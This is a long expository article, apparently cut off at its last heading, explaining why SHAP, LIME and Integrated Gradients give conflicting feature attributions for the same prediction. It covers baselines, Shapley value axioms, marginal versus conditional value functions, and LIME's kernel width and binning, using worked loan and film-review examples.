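# Why SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients disagree about the same prediction, and why no ground truth settles it

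## Feature attributions and what it means for them to disagree

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each method takes a model and one input, and returns a number for how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these explanations to justify decisions to the people concerned, guide human reviewers and show that they comply with regulations, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. Three of the best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, often return different numbers for the same prediction. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) observe in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that researchers still have no consensus on what a correct explanation would be.

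### A model and one of its predictions

A lender might use a model to score loan applications. Each application is a row of features, such as income, existing debt, years in the current job and number of missed payments. The model is a mathematical function that takes this row of numbers and returns one number, say the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. During training, an algorithm adjusted the function's parameters until its outputs fitted the outcomes of past loans reasonably well. The lender approves applicants whose score is above a threshold.

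If the function is a short formula, a loan officer can read the reasons for a rejection from it. But many models in use are too complex for this. A model may combine a thousand decision trees or be a neural network with millions of parameters, and nobody can follow the arithmetic from income to score. Attribution methods offer a substitute. They are *post hoc*, which means they explain the output of a finished model without changing it. They are also *local*, which means they explain one prediction, whereas a global explanation summarises a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ a good deal. Missed payments might be the strongest predictor of default across all applicants and still do little to explain one particular score, because this applicant, like almost everyone else, has none.

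Suppose the average applicant scores 0.60 and our applicant scores 0.42. An attribution (with invented figures) might give income −0.15, debt −0.08, years in the job +0.05 and missed payments 0.00. These add up to −0.18, the gap between the two scores. The sign of each entry shows whether the feature pushed the score up or down. We rank the features by size, ignoring the sign, so income is first here and debt second.

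The three methods arrive at their lists by different routes:

- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, runs the model on many altered versions of the input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, with the versions closest to the original counting most.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the features as players in a cooperative game and gives each one its Shapley value, meaning its average added value over all orders in which the players can join.
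- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and accumulates the model's slope for each feature along the way.

### What "without this feature" means

To find out how much income contributed to a score, we would like to compare the score with what it would have been without income. But the model needs all four of its inputs to produce a score, and Lundberg and Lee point out that most models cannot handle arbitrary missing inputs. Entering zero doesn't help much either, because it describes an applicant who has no income, not one whose income is unknown.

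So every method has to substitute something for the missing feature. The *baseline* is the input, or set of inputs, that stands for "the feature is absent". Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people ordinarily assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For image recognition they suggest a completely black image, since it should leave the model with a neutral prediction, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent.

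*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found that 26 existing methods, including SHAP and LIME, all simulate removing features. Some methods substitute a fixed neutral value, some average the model's output over many substitute values, and some train a separate model for each subset of features. Hwang and colleagues illustrate the averaging approach with a loan applicant who has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan request. To treat payment history as absent, SHAP keeps the applicant's savings and loan size, fills in payment histories from a background dataset and averages the resulting scores.

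The choice of baseline can change the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example in which the model multiplies two features, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂, and the input is (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second feature differs between the baseline and the input. The model, prediction and method are the same in both cases. Neither attribution is a mistake, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

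The same thing can happen to our rejected applicant if her income is exactly average. Income may well get a score near zero when she is compared with the average applicant, but it may rank as the main reason for the rejection when she is compared with a typical *approved* applicant, who earns more. Both comparisons are reasonable, and she couldn't tell from the ranking alone which one the lender had used.

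### Three things that go by the name of disagreement

Before asking which of two attributions is right, we should check that they conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with these methods and asked what they would count as a disagreement. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction.

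Almost none of them counted a difference in the raw numbers as disagreement. Of the 25, 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted linear model while SHAP returns shares of the model's output. If one method scores three features 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and another scores them 30, 20 and 10, the scores differ only by a common factor of 100, so a reader learns the same thing from both.

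The interviewees cared about order and sign. Of these, 21 considered the set of top features, usually the first five or ten, the most critical piece of information, and counted a different set as a disagreement. Eighteen counted a different order within the top features as a disagreement, and 19 counted a different sign. One recalled a loan denial in which one method showed bankruptcy contributing to the denial and another showed it counting against the denial. The interviewee was willing to trust the model's prediction on the first account but not on the second. Another regularly checked whether salary outranked credit score. Differences like these matter most here because they change what the reader concludes.

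The remaining kind of disagreement comes from random sampling. Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from random samples. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant, Alice, whom a credit model rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run on the same model and application replaces all three with savings, checking account status and credit history.

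It takes surprisingly little noise to do this. If three features have scores of 0.052, 0.050 and 0.049, a wobble of 0.003 is enough to put them in any order, even though no score has changed by an amount that anyone would care about. LIME also draws random samples, so it has the same weakness. Integrated Gradients with one fixed baseline has no random step. The practical consequence is that a single SHAP ranking and a single LIME ranking can differ without showing any conflict between the *methods*: somebody first has to rerun each one and see how much it differs from itself. (Retraining the model can also change the attributions, but then they describe a different function, and there is no reason to expect them to match.)

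### The same linear model, ranked two ways

With the noise removed, the methods can still rank features in different orders, even for a linear model with only two features.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, take a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

*C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂

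The weights are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment is far more important by weight. Suppose the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The predicted capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second, so the first ranks higher by contribution.

Neither ranking is in error. The weights are the right thing to look at when deciding where to put the next dollar, and the contributions are the right thing to look at when asking where the $115,000 came from. In general, the contribution of feature *i* in a linear model is

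weight × distance from the baseline = *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)

where *x′ᵢ* is the baseline value. The figures above use a baseline of zero, which is a choice like any other. Suppose instead that the comparison is with a typical investor who has $98,000 in the first investment and nothing in the second. The distances are now $2,000 and $1,000, and the order flips back.

| | First investment | Second investment | Ranks first |
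|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.05 | 10 | Second |
| Contribution, baseline (0, 0) | $105,000 | $10,000 | First |
| Contribution, baseline ($98,000, 0) | $2,100 | $10,000 | Second |

The sign can change as well. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives an example with the input (1, −1), where the second feature has a weight of −1. From a baseline of zero, that feature's contribution is (−1) × (−1) = +1. In the loan model, debt would normally have a negative weight, since more debt means a lower score, but an applicant with less debt than the baseline gets a positive contribution from it. A list of weights and a list of contributions can therefore show opposite signs for the same feature without conflicting.

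Weights also depend on the units of the feature. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the weight on income becomes a thousand times larger and may move to the top of the list, although every applicant's score stays the same. Income's contribution stays the same too, because its distance from the baseline shrinks by the same factor. Unlike the harmless rescaling of a whole list, this changes only the weight on income.

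*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) therefore recommends comparing the two kinds of score, slopes and contributions, separately. A single list of scores can't capture both. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that even a linear model with *D* features has *D* + 1 parameters (the weights plus a constant), so *D* scores are too few to summarise it. Some papers call slopes "local" and contributions "global", which is easy to confuse with the more common use of "local" to mean about a single prediction.

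The conflict between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is also easiest to resolve for linear models. Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP, when it treats the features as independent, gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average. Integrated Gradients gives each feature its weight times its distance from whatever baseline the user picks, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere along the path. The two methods therefore agree exactly when the baseline is the average. In this setting, any difference between them comes from the baseline, and one can settle it by asking which comparison the reader wanted.

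### When the rankings still conflict

With a nonlinear model, that way out is no longer guaranteed. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example using the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), which can be restated as a loan. A lender calculates one ceiling from the applicant's income and another from her collateral, then offers the smaller of the two. The income ceiling is 1 and the collateral ceiling is 3 (in units of $10,000), so the offer is 1. The baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients credits the entire offer to income, because income sets the lower ceiling at every point on the straight line up from zero. The Shapley value gives income and collateral ½ each, because raising either ceiling from zero on its own leaves the offer at zero.

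The two rankings differ even though the model is completely transparent, the baseline is the same, both lists add up to the offer, and no random sampling is involved. One list puts income alone at the top, while the other has a tie. Sundararajan and colleagues, who had reason to favour their own method, wrote that preferring one result over the other seemed "somewhat subjective".

If a SHAP program draws too few samples, it will estimate the Shapley values poorly, and running it with more samples can reveal the error. But this kind of check only tests a method against its own definition, so it doesn't help us choose between two different definitions that have both been implemented correctly.

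If two bathroom scales disagree, you can test each with a known weight. Testing attributions this way would require a *ground truth*, an independently known correct attribution, which Krishna and colleagues note is unavailable in most real applications. Inspecting the output is a poor substitute. If an attribution ranks the applicant's postcode first, the method may have misdescribed the model, or the model may really depend on postcodes, and you can't tell which from the ranking, however strange it looks. So when two methods rank the features of one prediction differently, and still do after matching baselines and repeated runs, it is unclear what would show that one of them is wrong.

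## SHAP: sharing out a prediction by Shapley values

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that is provably the only one satisfying certain axioms. This proof doesn't by itself settle a disagreement between methods, because it applies to games and doesn't determine how to turn a model into one.

### Shapley's game

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how partners might divide what they earn together. He treated the partnership as a game with a set of players and a function *v*, which gives the amount that each coalition (any subset of the players) could earn without the rest. Suppose Ana and Ben run a market stall. Ana alone would earn $60 a day and Ben alone $30, but together they earn $120.

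Ana's contribution to the $120 depends on who we imagine arriving first. If Ana opens the stall, she adds $60 and Ben then adds $60. If Ben opens it, he adds $30 and Ana then adds $90. The Shapley value averages each person's contribution over the two orders, so Ana gets $75 and Ben gets $45.

For *M* players the formula is

*φᵢ* = Σ [*s*! (*M* − *s* − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

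where the sum runs over every coalition *S* that leaves out player *i*, and *s* is the number of players in *S*. The second bracket is what player *i* adds on joining *S*. The first is the share of all *M*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to what the whole group earns. In feature attribution the usual name for this is completeness.
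- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games, a player's value in the combined game is the sum of her values in the two.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the main idea of the proof. The simplest games pay a fixed sum if certain players are all present and nothing otherwise. In these games, the properties require that the required players split the sum equally and everyone else gets zero. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so additivity determines how it is split too. The stall, for example, is the sum of a game that pays $60 if Ana is there, one that pays $30 if Ben is there, and one that pays $30 if both are. Ana gets $60 + $15 = $75 and Ben gets $30 + $15 =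 $45, as before.

### Features as players

Lundberg and Lee applied the rule to predictions. The players are the *M* input features, and a coalition is a set of features treated as known. The *value function* *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. It equals the average prediction when no features are known and the actual prediction when all of them are. For the rejected loan applicant, the Shapley values would divide among the features the gap of −0.18 between her score and the average.

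They based their case for the method on three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature missing from the original input. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as it does in another, its score in the first model is at least as high. According to their theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties among attributions that explain a prediction as a sum of one effect per feature. They concluded that any such method not based on Shapley values breaks local accuracy, consistency or both.

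Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the three properties are not quite enough to single out the Shapley values. Suppose the model multiplies three features, all equal to 1 in the input, and an absent feature counts as 0. A rule that always adds the features in the order first, second, third gives the entire output to the third, because the product stays at zero until the last feature is added. This rule has all three properties, but the Shapley values are ⅓ for each feature. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) adds a restricted form of symmetry and proves that the Shapley values are then unique.

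Lundberg and Lee also asked people recruited online to share out credit in short stories. In one story, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group wins a dollar for each correct answer by its best scorer, which comes to $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Across two such stories, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks. This is decent evidence that people find the sharing rule natural. But absence is easy to interpret in these stories, since a man who stays at home answers no questions. It is much less obvious what it means for a feature such as income to be absent.

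### Computing the values

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, gets the values out of a regression. It picks a set of features to keep, fills in the others from background data and records the model's average output. After doing this for many sets, it fits a linear model to the outputs, coding each feature as 1 if kept and 0 if filled in. The fitted coefficients estimate the Shapley values, provided that a set with *s* of the *M* features present gets the weight

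(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*)]

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of different sets of that size. This weighting is the *kernel* in the name. With four features, a set with one or three present gets a weight of ¼ and a set with two present gets ⅛. When *s* is 0 or *M*, the weight is infinite, which in practice forces the fitted model to match the average prediction and the actual prediction exactly.

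We can check this on the stall. The two one-person coalitions have equal weight, so the regression looks for the pair of numbers closest to 60 and 30 that adds up to 120. That pair is 75 and 45. LIME fits a similar regression with other weights, so its coefficients are generally not Shapley values. (Economists had published an equivalent formulation in 1988, as Lundberg and Lee discovered while writing their paper.)

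The regression uses each run of the model efficiently, but 30 features still give more than a billion sets to cover. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) note in *ExplainerPFN* that computing exact SHAP values for general models belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. Even estimating the values can be slow. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the time KernelSHAP needs to explain 137,778 predictions of patient mortality at about 300 hours.

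*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values efficiently for models built from them. An older method for trees, named after Saabas, also produces scores that add up to the prediction. However, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that it breaks consistency because it doesn't average over all feature orders.

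DeepSHAP works backwards through a neural network, computing Shapley values for each small component and combining them by the chain rule. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result can differ between networks that compute the same function in different ways. In the earlier example of a product of three features, DeepSHAP gives scores of ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network computes (*x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it computes *x*₁(*x*₂*x*₃). The Shapley values are ⅓ each in both cases. So a DeepSHAP ranking may differ from the Shapley ranking even when no sampling is involved.

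### One theorem, many value functions

In Shapley's setting, the function *v* is given. What Ana would earn alone, for example, is a fact about her and the market. A model doesn't determine a value for an incomplete set of features, so someone has to choose how to define *v*(*S*), and the uniqueness theorem applies only after that choice.

Lundberg and Lee defined *v*(*S*) as a *conditional* expectation, the average output over cases that share the known feature values. If we know that an applicant has a high income, we fill in her savings from people with high incomes. This average is hard to compute, so their software assumed that the features are independent and used the *marginal* expectation, which fills in savings from everybody. Sarpong and Commey note that the two expectations generally coincide only if the features are independent.

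A small example shows the difference. Let a model's output be *f* = *x*₁, where *x*₁ is income, and let *x*₂ be years of education, which the model ignores. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is *r*. The applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, so the input is (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal *v* | Conditional *v* |
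|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Education only | 0 | *r* |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values (income, education) | (1, 0) | (1 − *r*/2, *r*/2) |

The only difference is in the third row. Among people whose education is one standard deviation above average, income is *r* standard deviations above average. So in the conditional game, education adds *r* when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, an average of *r*/2. If the correlation is 0.8, income gets 0.6 and education gets 0.4, even though the model does not use education.

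Education can even rank first, although the model doesn't use it. If the applicant's education is 1.5 instead of 1, the conditional value of knowing only her education rises to 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the Shapley values become 0.4 for income and 0.6 for education.

This is consistent with the dummy property, which gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to *v*. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains that the property is about *v*, and education does add something to *v* in the conditional game. Shapley's theorem doesn't guarantee zero credit for a feature that *f* ignores. Both columns of the table satisfy all of Shapley's properties, and each is the unique attribution for its own game.

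### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that the marginal version is the correct one, although Lundberg and Lee's software used it only as an approximation to the conditional version. Learning that an applicant has many years of education raises our estimate of her income, but typing a larger number into the education field does not change the income field. They say an explanation of a program's output should describe the effect of changing the fields, because the numbers in the fields cause the output. If we set some fields by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, the average output is exactly the marginal expectation.

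They backed this up with experiments on linear models, using simulated data with 3 and 10 features and real measurements from smartphone sensors. The marginal scores came closer to the known contributions than the conditional ones did. That result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the "known contribution", weight times distance from the average, is the marginal Shapley value. The case for marginal scores therefore has to rest on the causal argument.

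Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion by arguing from the axioms. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of the ten features in the data. Conditional Shapley values computed from the training data were still nonzero for those seven. In a discrimination audit, such scores could convince someone that a model uses gender when it doesn't.

They also found that the conditional averages are hard to estimate. If no other patient shares any of a patient's measurements, then each measurement matches only her own record. The first feature to join gets the whole gap between her prediction and the average, and the others get nothing. Each feature joins first equally often, so they all end up with equal scores, whatever the model is. One can average over similar patients instead, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be, and no setting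 is obviously right.

Their oddest example uses the model 100*x* + *y* and three equally likely inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising *y* from 0 to 1 while *x* stays at 1 raises the output by 1, but the conditional score of *y* calculated from the formula falls from about +16 to about −8. In this data, *y* = 0 occurs only with *x* = 1, so it indicates a high output and *y* receives a positive score.

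Sundararajan and Najmi propose an alternative, Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent features from one fixed baseline input. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies Shapley's properties and two more, one about units of measurement and one about increasing functions. Replacing the condition on increasing functions with one on proportional shares gives Integrated Gradients. The uniqueness result for Baseline Shapley is about the model *f* itself, but the user still has to pick the baseline.

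### Applicants who could not exist

The marginal version has a problem too, because it can average over the model's outputs for impossible inputs. Suppose a lender records age and years in the current job. To treat years in the job as unknown for a 22-year-old, the marginal method fills in values from all applicants, including some who have been in their jobs for 30 years. The training data contains no 22-year-old with 30 years of service, so nothing in training kept the model's output sensible for that combination.

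For this reason, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence may give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. They extended KernelSHAP to draw the missing values from distributions that respect the dependence between features. They take the conditional values as the true Shapley values and measure accuracy against them. Janzing and colleagues disagree about what counts as wrong, and think this extension makes SHAP worse.

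Impossible inputs can mislead models in practice. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that an image model correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the model switches to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A method that scores regions by blacking them out would wrongly rate the irrelevant parts as important. Black patches are a cruder replacement than values drawn from real data, but both can give the model impossible inputs.

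To fix this, they add a small correction to the model's outputs, fitted so that predictions on blacked-out inputs match those on the originals. On the brain scans, the correction improved the rankings from both SHAP and LIME, judged by whether the top-ranked regions alone were enough to preserve the prediction. But the attributions then describe the corrected model, which may not satisfy a user who wants to explain the original.

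### True to the model or true to the data

Suppose two features always have the same value. The models *f* = *x*₁ and *g* = *x*₂ then make identical predictions for every case that can occur. Marginal Shapley values give all the credit to the first feature in *f* and to the second in *g*, while conditional values split it equally in both. Conditional values therefore don't show which feature a model uses. Marginal values do, but if you want to know which features carry information about the outcome, their answer depends on which of the two models training happened to produce.

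In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither value function is right in general, and that the choice between them depends on whether the user wants to explain the model or the world.

Their example of the first is lending. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, then reset up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. As they explain, resetting a feature in a linear model changes the model's output by exactly that feature's marginal score, so the experiment illustrates the recommendation more than it tests it.

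The second example, which is harder to dismiss, uses real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of 1,000 genes. The first model was a lasso, a kind of regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But marginal values did about as well with an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. For finding the relevant genes, it may therefore be better to change the model than the attribution method.

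Anyone using SHAP to learn about the world should be careful about relying on one model. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models to identify people who had had a heart attack from ten features. The models were about equally accurate, but body mass index came last in two of the SHAP rankings, seventh in another and third in the fourth.

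Credit for unused features can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index a share because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They suggest that the same effect could reveal a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its designers had removed, though they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find the stand-ins. Sundararajan and Najmi consider credit for unused features a fault, and they are right if the question is whether the model uses a feature. Adding body mass index to the explanation also lowered the scores of the features that the model did use, so with conditional values somebody can change a ranking by adding a column that the model doesn't use.

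Others doubt that choosing the value function by purpose is enough. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that these explanations fail to serve their purpose in general, because of their mathematical properties and because they don't fit what people expect from an explanation. It advises against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful in its proper context. That is more or less the exception the 2020 paper allows, but the two sides differ over how often users are in such a setting. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a separate criticism that starts from a logical definition of relevance.

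*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a third value function, based on the real-world causal relations between the features, which Janzing and colleagues deliberately leave out. In the example with income and education, suppose that education's effect on income accounts for the whole correlation. Giving people more education would then raise their incomes, so education gets *r*/2, as in the conditional version. If income affects education instead, or if something else affects both, changing education does not change income, so education gets nothing. The method needs causal knowledge that the data alone may not supply.

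Chen and colleagues call the marginal version "interventional" because it intervenes on the program's inputs, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the same word for the version that follows causal relations in the data. Two SHAP analyses with that label may therefore have used different value functions. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats all three versions as legitimate for different purposes, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them as a source of controversy.

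Even after fixing the value function, the analyst must choose which model output to explain. A credit model can report a probability, the logarithm of the odds, or a yes or no. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that this choice can change the sign of a feature's Shapley value and which feature matters most.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich take the "true to the data" side to its limit with a tool that estimates Shapley-style scores from a table of inputs and predictions, without running the model. They accept that this cannot recover a particular model's scores, since different models can produce the same predictions and have different Shapley values. They aim instead for the attribution most typical of models that produce such data. The tool might give a rejected applicant a reasonable guess about what usually drives decisions like hers, but it couldn't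 show whether this lender's model used her income or her education.

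## LIME: fitting a simple model around the input

LIME's results, like SHAP's, depend on what it means for a feature to be absent, but they also depend on how far from the input LIME looks. LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, where "model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's outputs, not its inner workings. It fits a linear model, called a *surrogate*, to imitate the original model only near one input, and reports the surrogate's coefficients. The altered versions of that input, together with their weights, make up the *neighbourhood*. Changing the neighbourhood can change the coefficients, even when the surrogate fits well.

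### The algorithm

Suppose a model scores film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and we want to explain its score of 0.7 for the review "not bad".

LIME first describes the input using features a person can understand. The model may turn words into long lists of numbers, but the surrogate receives only a 1 for each word present and a 0 for each word absent. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues use patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME greys out a patch to make it absent.

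LIME then draws altered versions at random, by choosing how many words to keep and which ones, and runs the model on each. A two-word review has only four versions (the scores are invented):

| Version | "not" | "bad" | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| bad | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each version *z* gets a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original *x*:

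*π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

This is the exponential kernel, and *σ* is its *width*. A version at distance *σ* gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2*σ* gets 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images.

Finally, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where *z′* is the list of ones and zeros for version *z*. The sum is the surrogate's squared error, with nearby versions counting most. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues make infinite for any surrogate with more than *K* features. Trying every set of *K* features would take too long, so they let a lasso pick the *K* features and then refit the coefficients by weighted least squares. These coefficients are the explanation.

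For "not bad", the coefficients depend on *σ*. With a very narrow kernel, the empty review gets almost no weight compared with the one-word reviews. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 0.6 and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.3, so the coefficients are close to 0.6 and 0.3. With a very wide kernel, all four versions have equal weight. The surrogate then averages the effect of "bad" with "not" present (+0.3) and absent (−0.4), which gives "bad" a coefficient of −0.05. The coefficient of "not" is 0.25. The coefficient of "bad" changes sign although the model and its four scores are the same, and each pair of coefficients is the best linear fit in its own neighbourhood.

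LIME can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, the explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

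They also tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that were simple enough to read directly, using at most ten words for any review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words the model used. This is good evidence that it can pick out the relevant features of a simple model, though the test did not check whether it ranked them in the right order.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of patches will explain the label, because the tone covers the whole picture. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. One can detect the second problem by measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered versions of the input.

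### Tables of numbers

There is no obvious way to delete an income from an input as one would delete a word, so the public LIME software sorts values into bins, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. By default, it divides each continuous feature into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data. To alter a loan application, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from inside that bin. The surrogate receives a 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the applicant's value, and a 0 if it doesn't. The surrogate's coefficient for income therefore applies to a condition such as "income below $30,000", not to the amount of income.

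The software picks the bins independently, so it can produce impossible applicants, as marginal SHAP does.

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out which coefficients this procedure settles on when the number of altered rows is large. They kept the software's default settings except that they switched off feature selection and ignored a small penalty on large coefficients. When the kernel is wide, their formula reduces to

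coefficient = average output with the feature in the applicant's bin − average output with it in the other bins

The default kernel is so wide that I would hesitate to call the neighbourhood local. The weight of an altered row is exp(−*k*/2*ν*²), where *k* is the number of features that fall outside our rejected applicant's bins and *ν* is the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75*d*) for *d* features. A row that shares no bins with the applicant therefore has a weight of exp(−⅔), or 0.51, however many features there are. That is about half the weight of a row that shares all her bins.

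Some of the formula's consequences are reassuring. A feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's function.

When LIME groups feature values into bins, two applicants who fall in the same bins get the same explanation even if the model scores them differently. The surrogate cannot match both scores, so completeness fails for at least one of them. An applicant who earns a few dollars more may cross into the next bin and get a quite different explanation.

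### Used features that score near zero

Binning can also give a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model uses. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg show that each coefficient is the feature's weight times the difference between the mean of the input's own bin and the average of the other bins' means, so the coefficient is zero when those two values are equal.

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, its weight is 1 and its value in our input is 1. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input falls in the third bin and the other three means average −0.83, so the coefficient is the difference, 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input now falls in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the other four means also average 0, so the coefficient is 0.

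They confirmed this in an experiment with a ten-feature linear model and an input near the centre of the data. Increasing the number of bins from four to five moved every coefficient close to zero.

A score near zero can be reasonable, because an input close to the average makes only a small contribution relative to the average. Here that contribution is 1, and neither 3.33 nor 0 is close to it. With four bins there is no middle bin, so the software has to treat a nearly average value as either high or low. If the value were −1 instead of 1, the coefficient would be −3.33. The number of bins is a setting of the explanation software, not the model, so whether a feature matters shouldn't depend on it.

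Kernel width can have the same effect in a different version of the algorithm. An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), weighted each altered row by its actual distance from the input instead of by the number of matching bins. The model was *f* = 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, with eight further features that it ignored. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model's two weights are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was about zero but the first was not. With the software's default weighting, this cannot happen to a linear model because the width cancels out of the formula.

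It doesn't cancel for nonlinear models. When the same authors fitted a smooth nonlinear model to wine-quality data and varied the width, the coefficient of one feature changed sign. A user would have concluded that the feature raised the prediction or lowered it, depending on which width they had tried.

Because LIME counts bins instead of measuring distance, it can also give a high score to a feature that has no effect near the input. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on two features, and its output was flat except in one raised region. LIME gave the first feature a high score even at inputs far from this region, where small changes to the input made no difference to the output, because these inputs happened to share a bin with the region on that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that such coincidences should be rarer when there are many features.

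### Gaussian noise and the average slope

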